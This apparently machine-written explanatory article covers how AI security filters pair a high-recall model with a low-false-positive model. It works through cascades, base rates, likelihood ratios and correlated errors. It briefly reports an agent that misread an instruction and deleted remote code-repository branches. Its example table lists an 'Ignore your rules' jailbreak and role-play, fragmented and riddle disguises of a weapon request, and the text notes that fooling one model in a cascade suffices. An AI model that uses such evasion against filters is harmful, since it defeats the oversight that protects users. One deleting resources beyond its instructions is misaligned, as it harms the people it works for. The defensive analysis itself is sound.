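# Pairing a high-recall model with a low-false-positive model in AI security filters

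## Why can one filter not catch every attack and leave ordinary users alone?

An AI security filter is software that looks for signs of attack in the text going into and out of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Nearly all of that text is harmless, and the filter has to find the rest and stop it before it does damage.

The two attacks that matter most here are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse, such as help making a chemical weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *PromptShield* because an injection need not ask for anything forbidden. For example, an email assistant that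 sends a message on a stranger's orders may break no safety rule, even though its user never asked for the message.

A chatbot has two obvious places for a filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, check the prompt before the model receives it and the answer before the user does, so a jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past both checks. Agents, meaning LLMs that act through tools such as a mail client or a command line, add two more places: the text that the tools return and the actions that the agent proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes filters at both of these places in the company's programming agent. One scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent, and the other decides whether risky commands may run. A dangerous action can also occur without an attacker. Anthropic's incident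 log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Such actions count toward a filter's error rates in the same way as attacks.

### What does the checking

Small text classifiers are the cheapest filters to add. These neural networks learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, then give each new text a score between 0 and 1. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen of them, ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

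An LLM can also be prompted to act as a judge, without special training. The two judges in Liu's comparison had 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each was given the user's request and one piece of tool output, and was asked whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer.

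A linear probe reads no text. While an LLM processes a token (a word or part of one), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it has learned, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W the list of weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the classifier adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on its chat filter, calculates that for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate model with 4 billion parameters. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes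 using probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, reports that probes trained on short texts failed to generalize to long ones.

(There are odder designs. One filter in Xin and colleagues' comparison looks for telltale patterns in a model's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust its weights.)

### One threshold, two kinds of error

All of these models can produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter flags an item. Recall is the share of real attacks that the filter flags, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The table applies three thresholds to nine invented requests.

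| Request | Attack? | Score | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore your rules", then a request for weapon instructions | yes | 0.97 | flag | flag | flag |
| Lecture notes on how prompt injection works | no | 0.91 | pass | flag | flag |
| The weapon request inside a role-play | yes | 0.88 | pass | flag | flag |
| The weapon request in pieces, scattered through a program | yes | 0.61 | pass | flag | flag |
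| A nurse's question about overdoses | no | 0.55 | pass | pass | flag |
| A script that deletes old log files | no | 0.42 | pass | pass | flag |
| The weapon request as a riddle | yes | 0.35 | pass | pass | flag |
| A cover letter | no | 0.10 | pass | pass | pass |
| A pancake recipe | no | 0.03 | pass | pass | pass |
| **Recall** | | | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| **False-positive rate** | | | 0% | 20% | 60% |

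No threshold classifies all nine inputs correctly, because the lecture notes score higher than three of the four attacks. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate can each rise or stay the same.

Each threshold gives the filter one operating point, a pair of recall and false-positive rate. The filter's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It runs from the corner where the filter flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along this curve, so getting higher recall at the same false-positive rate requires a better filter or more information.

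In practice, a filter can miss most attacks and still block too many harmless inputs. Jacob and colleagues ran PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, on their own benchmark. At the default threshold of 0.5, it had a recall of 22.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.9%. They doubted that any provider would accept wrongly blocking about 3% of harmless use. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 lowered the false-positive rate to 1.0%, but recall fell to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate on its own test data, so the trade-off depends on the test data as well as the filter.

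Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless item. AUC is a poor guide for anyone who needs few false alarms, because it averages over the whole curve, while a deployed filter operates at the far left, where false-positive rates are low. On that benchmark, PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a 1% false-positive rate PromptGuard caught 12.8% of the attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4%.

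### Why rare attacks make small error rates large

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The base rate, the share of requests that are attacks, is 1 in 10,000. A filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 99 of the attacks, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are attacks, would be 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%.

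In general, with base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

When attacks are rare (b is tiny), false alarms far outnumber caught attacks unless the false-positive rate F is tiny too. In the example, perfect recall would catch only one more attack and leave the 10,000 false alarms unchanged. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would reduce false alarms to about 500 and raise precision to about 17%, which still leaves about five false alarms for every real attack.

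That second calculation generously keeps recall at 99%. The detector that Jacob and colleagues trained themselves, on a model of 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier one on their benchmark, with an AUC of 0.998. Its recall was 94.8% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. Here is what those rates would mean for the same million requests:

| Filter | False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
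|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 99% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Invented example, stricter | 0.05% | 99% | 99 | about 500 | 17% |
| Jacob and colleagues' detector | 1% | 94.8% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The same detector, stricter | 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | about 500 | 9% |

So one of the strongest single filters in that comparison must either raise about 10,000 false alarms a day or miss more than half of the attacks. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because Jacob and colleagues picked the thresholds on the same data they tested on, which they say they should not have done.

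Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper first gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. These are the same numbers as in the example of the million requests. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to judge a positive result by the test's 99% accuracy and forget how many healthy people took the test.

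Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which touches ten records. Even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are genuine. At that false-positive rate, lowering recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. He concluded that false alarms limit what such a system can do far more than missed attacks do. Axelsson said the base rate was his own guess, but the conclusion holds for any base rate that small. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he added that he expected most people to have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false, based on research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

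Test sets tend to hide this problem because their builders fill them with attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors, a simple statistical model of which tools an agent calls and how, had an AUC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. On their test set, where half of the records were attacks, those rates give a precision of about 80%. The same detector has a precision of 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, with about twelve false alerts for every true one, and a precision of 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%. Nobody knows the true attack rate for agents, so the 2% is an assumption, though not an obviously pessimistic one.

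### Which harmless items set off the alarm

A false-positive rate also depends on whose harmless traffic the filter checks. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of plainly harmless records but 39% of the harmless records in their benchmark that were designed to be hard to tell from attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, found that when detectors wrongly flagged harmless text full of security vocabulary, they often gave it scores close to 1, and raising the threshold does little to fix such errors. People who write about security as part of their job will therefore get far more refusals than the average false-positive rate suggests.

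In Liu's comparison, a classifier called PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to "Password updated.", a message from a banking tool. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. This would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because a single task involves several outputs and one flag is enough to block it.

The same comparison also contains the best evidence for using a single filter. A classifier from Horizon-Labs, whose training data included agent-style text, flagged none of those 339 harmless outputs. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of them in a second set of agent tasks. But its recall was 38% on a third benchmark, which hides instructions in emails, tables and programming advice. The attacks were also fixed texts, and Liu expects attackers who adapt to a particular detector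 to do better. A sample of 339 harmless outputs is also too small to distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from one of half a percent, which would mean 5,000 false alarms a day at a million requests a day.

### A flag that leads to a second look

Everything so far assumes that the filter refuses whatever it flags. Each false alarm then denies somebody an answer or keeps a task from being finished, so the operator has to keep the threshold high and accept the missed attacks. A flag can instead send the item to another model, which examines it more closely and clears it if it is harmless. A false alarm then takes some computing and perhaps a short wait.

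The first model can therefore have a higher false-positive rate. Suppose the operator of the million-request service lowers the threshold until the filter flags 5% of harmless traffic. Refusing those 50,000 harmless requests a day would be intolerable, but checking them again only means running a slower model on about one request in twenty. The slower model's task is also easier because attacks are more common among the flagged requests. If the filter flags 99 of the 100 attacks, about 1 flagged request in 500 is an attack, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the full traffic.

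Such an arrangement is a cascade, in which the first model checks everything and aims for high recall, and the second checks only what the first flags and aims for few false positives. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first model can then be weaker and cheaper to run than a single filter would need to be. By Anthropic's own measurements on a month of live traffic, the first stage of its chat filter flagged about 5.5% of requests. Users would have lost all of those requests if every flag had led to a refusal, but the whole filter refused only 0.05% of requests.

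The second check lowers recall, because the second model will clear some real attacks along with the false alarms. It also can't catch attacks that the first model misses, since those never reach it.

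## How can the answers of two models be combined?

When two models judge the same request, the filter needs a rule for combining their answers into one decision. A cascade follows one such rule. In the example below, one rule produces about 200 times as many false alarms as another with the same pair of models.

In this invented pair, model A has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 8%, while model B has a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On the service with a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, A alone would catch 98 attacks and raise about 80,000 false alarms. B alone would catch 92 and raise about 5,000.

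### Block only if both models flag

1. Run A on the request.
2. If A does not flag it, let it through.
3. If A flags it, run B.
4. If B flags it too, block it. Otherwise let it through.

The basic cascade runs model A on every request and model B only on the requests A flags, and it blocks a request only if both models flag it. Its decisions are the same as if both models ran on every request, because a request that A clears passes whatever B's answer is. In the example, A flags about 80,000 requests, so B runs on 8% of the traffic.

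Calculating the pair's error rates from each model's own rates requires an assumption, which Haker, Wells and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Classifiers Using Their Receiver Operating Characteristics and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, make for software that reads medical images. The two models' answers must be independent once the truth is known. Among attacks, A's answer must carry no information about B's, and the same must hold among harmless requests. (The models may still agree most of the time overall, since both tend to flag attacks and pass everything else.) A flags 98% of the attacks, and B then flags 92% of those. Writing RA and RB for the two recalls and FA and FB for the two false-positive rates:

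recall = RA × RB = 0.98 × 0.92 = 90.2%

false-positive rate = FA × FB = 0.08 × 0.005 = 0.04%

The pair therefore catches 90 attacks a day and raises about 400 false alarms. Compared with B alone, it misses two more attacks and raises 4,600 fewer false alarms. Real models often fail on the same inputs, so the actual false-alarm rate is probably higher than 0.04%.

The cascade cannot catch more attacks than A does, whether or not the two models are independent. Its recall is A's recall multiplied by the share of A's catches that B confirms, so even a perfect B would leave this cascade at A's 98%. If the operator raised A's threshold until A caught only 80% of attacks, the cascade could not catch more than 80%, however good B was. An attacker also needs to fool only one of the two models to get through.

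Step 4 assumes that B gives an answer, but calls to large models sometimes fail or run out of budget. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a cascade that judges whether simulated attacks on an AI system succeeded. They gave it a third verdict, "unscoreable", for such cases because other tools record them as failed attacks, which makes the system under test look safer than it is. A live filter must either block or pass the request, so its operator has to decide in advance which it will do when B gives no answer.

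Cascades became well known through the Viola-Jones face detector of 2001. It checked windows of many sizes and positions in a photograph, and almost none of them contained a face, just as almost no requests are attacks. The designers reasoned that if each of ten stages kept 99% of the faces and wrongly kept 30% of everything else, the cascade would have a recall of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a false-positive rate of 0.30¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. Each stage could therefore let through many false positives. A first stage with two simple features kept all the faces in a validation set and discarded 60% of the other windows, using about 60 processor instructions per window. The finished detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but on a standard test set it computed an average of only about ten features per window.

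In the face detector's formula, each stage's rates refer only to the windows that reached that stage, so the formula does not assume that the stages are independent. Those windows are harder than average because earlier stages have already removed the easy ones. The same formula is exact for A and B if B's rates are measured on the requests that A flags. It relies on independence only when someone measures B on ordinary traffic and assumes that its rates will be the same on the requests that A flags.

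### Block if either model flags

1. Run A on the request. If A flags it, block it.
2. If A does not flag it, run B.
3. If B flags it, block it. Otherwise let it through.

An attack now gets through only if both models miss it, and a harmless request gets through only if both clear it. Under independence:

recall = 1 − (1 − RA)(1 − RB) = 1 − 0.02 × 0.08 = 99.8%

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − FA)(1 − FB) = 1 − 0.92 × 0.995 = 8.5%

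The pair misses an attack about once a week, but it refuses nearly 85,000 harmless requests a day. It also saves little computing, since B must check the 92% of traffic that A passes. The pair's false-positive rate is nearly the sum of the two models' rates, so the rule suits models that each have a very low rate. When one filter checks a chatbot's prompts and another checks its answers, the pair already follows this rule, because either filter can stop the exchange.

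As Haker and colleagues point out, requiring agreement lowers recall along with false positives, and accepting either flag raises both. Neither rule is therefore simply better than using one model. The benefit comes from readjusting the thresholds afterwards. For example, an operator who has a false-positive rate of 0.04% but can tolerate 0.1% can lower A's or B's threshold to catch more attacks.

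### Let the first model settle the clear cases

1. Run A and look at its score.
2. If the score is below a low threshold, let the request through.
3. If the score is above a high threshold, block the request without running B.
4. If the score falls between the two, run B and follow its answer.

Medicine has a name for this arrangement. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, which covers tests that doctors perform in sequence, lists it as "believe the extreme": the review describes a second test that only patients with an indeterminate first result receive. (Requiring both tests to be positive is "believe the negative", and accepting either is "believe the positive".)

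For the example, let A's low threshold be the one it already has, at which it flags 98% of attacks and 8% of harmless requests. At the high threshold, let it flag 64% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. The middle band then holds 34% of the attacks and 7.9% of the harmless requests. If B's recall and false-positive rate are the same inside the band as elsewhere:

recall = 0.64 + 0.34 × 0.92 = 95.3%

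false-positive rate = 0.001 + 0.079 × 0.005 = 0.14%

Both figures are higher than the basic cascade's 90.2% and 0.04%. The only difference is that this rule blocks requests that A scores above the high threshold but B would have cleared, while the basic cascade lets them through. These include about five of the 100 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so recall and false positives both rise. Recall still can't exceed 98%, because attacks that A scores below the low threshold never reach B.

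| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Requests that B checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 98% | 8% | 98 | about 80,000 | none |
| B alone | 92% | 0.5% | 92 | about 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Both must flag | 90.2% | 0.04% | 90 | about 400 | about 80,000 |
| Either may flag | 99.8% | 8.5% | nearly 100 | about 84,600 | about 920,000 |
| A settles clear cases | 95.3% | 0.14% | 95 | about 1,400 | about 79,000 |

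The high threshold saves only about 1,000 calls to B, so its main benefit here is the extra recall. The risk is that A will flag a harmless request with high confidence, as PIGuard did with the banking message "Password updated," without B ever checking it.

The theory behind the middle band goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which covers recognition systems that may "reject" an input, meaning they decline to classify it. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow's model assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to declining. The best strategy is to decline whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for declining.

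In a filter, declining means escalating to B. Let p be the probability, judging by A's score, that the request is an attack. Letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed attack (M), and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a wrong refusal (W). If a second look costs E, escalation is the cheapest choice when both of those exceed E, which happens when

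E/M < p < 1 − E/W

With E at 1, W at 100 and M at 100,000, the operator should escalate everything with a probability between 0.001% and 99%. The band is wide because E is small compared with W and M, the losses from the two kinds of mistake. Since B also makes mistakes, E has to include the expected loss from them as well as the computing.

### Average the two scores

1. Run both models and convert each score to a logit.
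2. Take a weighted average of the two logits.
3. If the average is above a single threshold, block the request. Otherwise let it through.

The logit of a score p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.97 becomes 3.5 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2. Averaging logits preserves the difference between a confident score and an extremely confident one, which averaging the raw scores would almost erase.

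The average takes account of how high or low each model's score is. If A scores a request at 0.97 and B scores it at 0.40, a rule that needs two flags passes it when both thresholds are 0.5, because B's score is too low. The equally weighted average of the logits is 1.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.82. If both models score another request at 0.55, the two-flag rule blocks it, but its average is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.7, the average blocks the first request and passes the second, the opposite of what the two-flag rule does.

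The recall and false-positive rate of this rule depend on how the scores are distributed, including how far above or below the thresholds they fall, so they can't be calculated from the four numbers in the example. The rule also requires choosing a weight. When Cunningham and colleagues combined a linear probe with a small LLM trained as a classifier, equal weights came close to the best result, though they compared the weights on the same data they used for testing.

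The plain averaging rule also needs B's score for every request, whereas a cascade runs B on only some of them. Anthropic's production filter avoids this by averaging the scores only for exchanges that its probe escalates. Like any cascade, it misses attacks that the probe fails to escalate, but its final decision still uses the probe's score and not just the yes-or-no result.

### Use the first model as a topic filter

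1. Run a small model that checks whether the exchange concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology.
2. If it does not, let it through.
3. If it does, run a judge that checks whether the exchange contains help that the chatbot should refuse.
4. If the judge flags it, block it. Otherwise let it through.

The two models in a cascade can also have different tasks, with flags from both still required. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's filters run a fast topic classifier before a more compute-intensive classifier, while Anthropic's first stage looks directly for jailbreak attempts. Recognizing biology is easier than recognizing bad intent, so a topic classifier can be small. It will also flag biology students' harmless questions, which then need a second check.

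The product formula is especially unreliable here. Suppose A is the topic filter and the 8% of harmless requests it passes to B are ordinary biology questions. B's false alarms will probably come from those same questions, since a model that checks for biological weapons is unlikely to flag a request about cooking. If all of them do, B's false-positive rate on the requests it receives is 6.25%, and the cascade raises the same 5,000 false alarms as B alone, rather than the 400 given by the formula. The topic filter then only reduces the number of calls to B, by 92%.

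A topic filter's recall depends on the attack having a recognizable subject. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a riddle that disguises a request to make hydrochloric acid as one about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". A topic filter might not recognize that as chemistry. Topic filters are even less suited to prompt injections, because an instruction to forward an email can appear in text on any subject.

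### How much evidence a flag provides

Precision is awkward for comparing models because it depends on the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a flag does not depend on the base rate. It is the model's recall divided by its false-positive rate, which gives how many times more likely the model is to flag an attack than a harmless request. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.08 = 12.25 for A and 0.92 / 0.005 = 184 for B.

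To use the ratio, multiply it by the odds that the request was an attack before the model looked at it:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

In the example the odds start at 1 to 9,999. A flag from A improves them to about 1 to 816. Under independence, B's ratio applies unchanged to the new odds, because A's answer has no effect on how often B flags an attack or a harmless request. The odds rise another 184 times, to about 1 to 4.4, which is a precision of 18%. The two ratios have multiplied, as the formulas for the two-flag rule also show:

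(RA × RB) / (FA × FB) = 12.25 × 184 = 2,254

Noumi and colleagues work through a case where attacks are more common. Their first scorer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, which they consider typical of the simple pattern-matching scorers that come with attack-testing tools. If 5% of 1,000 attempted attacks succeed, the scorer flags 330 attempts, of which only 45 are successes. A judge with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% then removes about 256 of the 285 false alarms and about seven of the 45 successes. The ratios of recall to false-positive rate are 3 for the scorer and 8.5 for the judge, their product is 25.5, and precision rises from 14% to 57%. These figures are calculated from assumed rates, and Noumi and colleagues warn that the gain disappears if the judge makes the same mistakes as the scorer.

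Reducing false positives increases both the ratio and precision far more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would raise B's ratio only from 184 to 200, while halving its false-positive rate would double the ratio to 368.

A clearance is also evidence, and its ratio is the share of attacks the model clears divided by the share of harmless requests it clears. This ratio is 0.02 / 0.92 = 0.022 for A and 0.08 / 0.995 = 0.080 for B. If A flags a request and B clears it, the combined ratio is 12.25 × 0.080, or about 0.98, so the request is about as likely to be an attack as one that neither model has checked.

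### Which rule is best?

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows how to combine the two models' answers for the highest recall within any fixed limit on the false-positive rate. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, presents it, the best rule is to flag every request whose likelihood ratio is above some cutoff. Blocking any group of requests adds some recall and uses up some of the permitted false positives, so the best order is to start with the group that adds the most recall per false positive and continue until the limit is reached.

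With two yes-or-no answers there are four groups:

| A's answer | B's answer | Share of attacks | Share of harmless requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | 90.16% | 0.04% | 2,254 |
| clear | flag | 1.84% | 0.46% | 4.0 |
| flag | clear | 7.84% | 7.96% | 0.98 |
| clear | clear | 0.16% | 91.54% | 0.002 |

The operator first blocks the top row, the requests that both models flag. This is the two-flag rule. Adding the second row, which only B flags, means blocking everything B flags. Adding the third, which only A flags, means blocking everything either model flags. A cascade cannot block the second row because B never sees those requests. This makes little difference, since the row contains about two attacks a day and 4,600 harmless requests.

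This sequence does not include using A alone. Blocking everything that B flags, plus a random 94% of what only A flags, gives the same 8% false-positive rate as A alone but raises recall from 98% to 99.4%. This comparison shows that using A alone wastes some of B's information, although nobody would want to refuse users at random in practice.

*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar, 2007) applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to any number of yes-or-no models. Two models allow sixteen rules, but the best ROC curve needs at most five of them, including "block everything" and "block nothing". If the models are independent and each is better than chance, the five always include "block if both models flag the input" and "block if either model flags it", because two flags then have the highest likelihood ratio and two clearances have the lowest.

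This guarantee fails without independence. In one invented case from Barreno and colleagues, blocking only what both models flag has a recall of 32.5% at a false-positive rate of 10%. Blocking what the first model flags and the second clears has a recall of 37.5% at the same false-positive rate, even though the second model is better than chance by itself.

Most real models produce scores, and the lemma applies to those as well. The threshold then goes on the joint likelihood ratio, which is how much more often attacks receive this particular pair of scores than harmless requests do. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), which deals with pairs of medical measurements, notes that any quantity that always rises with this ratio works equally well. The ratio's logarithm is one such quantity, and if the models are independent, it is the sum of the two models' log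 likelihood ratios. The logit of a well-calibrated score equals that model's log likelihood ratio plus a constant. Adding the two logits and applying one threshold is therefore the best possible rule when the models are independent and well calibrated, which is a good argument for averaging the logits.

Separate thresholds can only approximate the best boundary between blocked and allowed requests. On a chart of A's score against B's, a rule that blocks requests only when both models flag them covers a rectangle in the corner where both scores are high. The best boundary usually runs diagonally, because a very high score from one model can make up for a moderate score from the other. The rectangle therefore leaves out some strongly suspicious requests just beyond its edges and includes weaker ones near its inner corner.

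Some assumptions about the scores are needed to see how much this costs. Let each model's logits form one bell curve for harmless requests and another of the same width for attacks, far enough apart to reproduce the rates of A and B, and let the models be independent. At a false-positive rate of 0.04%, the rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Recall | Share of traffic that B checks |
|---|---|---|
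| Two flags, with the original thresholds | 90.2% | 8% |
| Two flags, with the best pair of thresholds | 91.0% | about 4.5% |
| A escalates as before, then one threshold on the weighted average | about 96% | 8% |
| One threshold on the weighted average for all requests | 97.3% | 100% |

Adjusting the separate thresholds gains less than one percentage point. Keeping A's score and averaging it with B's gains about six points, with no extra calls to B. The weights need not be exact, since equal weights on all requests would still give 97.2%. Real scores are less regular than these, and models with overlapping errors would gain less. Even when scores follow bell curves, a weighted average may not be the best combination. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* proves that if attack scores are more widely spread than harmless ones, the best combination can also involve the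 squares of the scores and their product.

An operator could in principle estimate the joint likelihood ratio directly, without these assumptions, but that takes a lot of labelled data. Haker and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if one model's scores need N examples, two models' scores together need about N². Barreno and colleagues had the same problem even with yes-or-no answers, because some combinations barely occurred in their training data. In the example, only about two attacks in 100 are cleared by A and flagged by B. Attackers also change their methods, which changes the scores that attacks receive and makes an old estimate of the ratio wrong. A weighted average is much easier to refit when that happens, because it needs only one weight and one threshold.

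## What happens when both models make the same mistakes?

The cascade of models A and B raises only 400 false alarms a day if the two models' errors are independent, but real models tend to make mistakes on the same text. Lecture notes on prompt injection are full of phrases from real attacks, so a harmless request to summarize them may score high with both models. In that case B, which the operator added to clear A's false alarms, confirms one instead.

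### A small correlation costs a lot

Count a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, and let ρ be the correlation between the two models' answers on harmless requests. It is zero if the answers are independent and positive if the models flag the same requests more often than chance would produce. The probability that both models flag a harmless request is then

FA·FB + ρ·√(FA(1 − FA)·FB(1 − FB))

where FA and FB are the two false-positive rates, 8% and 0.5% in the example. With ρ at 0.1 this gives

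0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.0191 = 0.0023

The cascade's false-positive rate rises from 0.04% to about 0.23%, which increases false alarms from 400 to about 2,300 a day. Precision falls from 18% to about 4%.

For this pair, a correlation of 0.1 is about 40% of the maximum. The share of harmless requests that both models flag can't exceed the 0.5% that B flags, which limits ρ to 0.24 at these error rates. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* states the corresponding limit for medical tests. Because the limit depends on the error rates, correlations are hard to compare between pairs of models with different rates. B's false-positive rate on the harmless requests that A has flagged is a more direct measure. It is 0.5% under independence and 2.9% when ρ is 0.1.

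The two models' results on attacks have their own correlation, separate from the one for benign inputs. Medical statisticians also calculate ρ separately for people with and without the disease, as in *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*. For attacks, the formula uses the two models' recalls instead of their false-positive rates. A positive correlation helps here, because B confirms more of the attacks that A catches. With ρ at 0.1, the cascade's recall rises slightly, from 90.2% to 90.5%.

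Shared mistakes have the opposite effect if either model's flag is enough to block a request. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in French sheep, gives the formulas for both rules. The correlation term raises recall when both tests must be positive and lowers it by the same amount when one positive is enough. The table applies the formulas to models A and B.

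| Rule | Measure | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | Recall | 90.2% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Both must flag | False alarms a day | about 400 | about 2,300 | about 5,000 |
| Either may flag | Recall | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Either may flag | False alarms a day | about 84,600 | about 82,700 | about 80,000 |

Recall falls only slightly under the "either" rule, but the share of attacks that get through more than triples, from 0.16% to 0.54%. This happens because, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes, when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the cases that the first one missed. B catches 92% of all attacks, but with ρ at 0.1 it catches only 73% of the ones that A misses.

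In the last column, A flags everything that B flags, so the cascade makes the same decisions as B alone, and the "either" rule makes the same decisions as A alone. The cascade still avoids 92% of the calls to B, as in the topic-filter example.

The ideal partner for A in a cascade would therefore flag the same attacks as A but pass the harmless requests that A flags by mistake. Disagreement between the models is not useful in itself. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the extreme case of two tests that always contradict each other. Requiring both to be positive would produce no false alarms, but it would also miss everyone who has the condition.

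### A second judge that copies the first

Noumi and colleagues model shared errors by assuming that the judge sometimes copies the first scorer's mistake and otherwise judges independently. The more often it copies, the closer its likelihood ratio comes to 1, at which point a flag from the judge provides no evidence.

A simple version shows how fast this happens. The judge sees only items that the scorer has flagged, so copying always means flagging. If the judge copies a share c of the time, right or wrong, and otherwise has recall R and false-positive rate F, its rates on those items become

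recall = c + (1 − c)R

false-positive rate = c + (1 − c)F

The next table applies these formulas to Noumi and colleagues' earlier example, in which 5% of the attacks succeed.

| Share copied | Judge's recall | Judge's false-positive rate | Judge's likelihood ratio | Precision of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 10% | 8.5 | 57% |
| 20% | 88% | 28% | 3.1 | 33% |
| 60% | 94% | 64% | 1.5 | 19% |
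| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 14% |

If the judge repeats one in five of the scorer's false alarms, more than half of the gain in precision is lost. If it repeats all of them, precision falls back to 14%, the same as with the scorer alone, and the operator still pays for the extra call. A better judge loses much of its benefit after repeating a smaller share of the false alarms. For B, which has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, repeating about one in 40 of A's false alarms is enough to produce the 0.23% in the earlier example.

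If B's 0.5% false-positive rate was measured on the same traffic that A screens, B can repeat at most about 6% of A's false alarms, because repeating more would push its overall rate above 0.5%. The cascade therefore can't raise more false alarms than B alone. But if B's rate comes from a benchmark of easier harmless text, this limit doesn't apply, and B may do far worse on the text A flags than its advertised rate suggests.

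Noumi and colleagues conclude that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay. They recommend a judge from another provider, a judge that uses a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something the first model cannot fake. Their rates are illustrative, so this advice rests on the mathematics and their experience building such tools. They say the judge in their own platform, Inspectra, is still a simple heuristic scorer, so the platform has not yet achieved the gain.

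### A probe and a classifier

The most direct evidence that a different kind of model helps comes from an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2026. They compared three classifiers, one of which was a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the chatbot model being protected. The other two were separate LLMs that read the text of the exchange. The small one was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one was about a third of its size.

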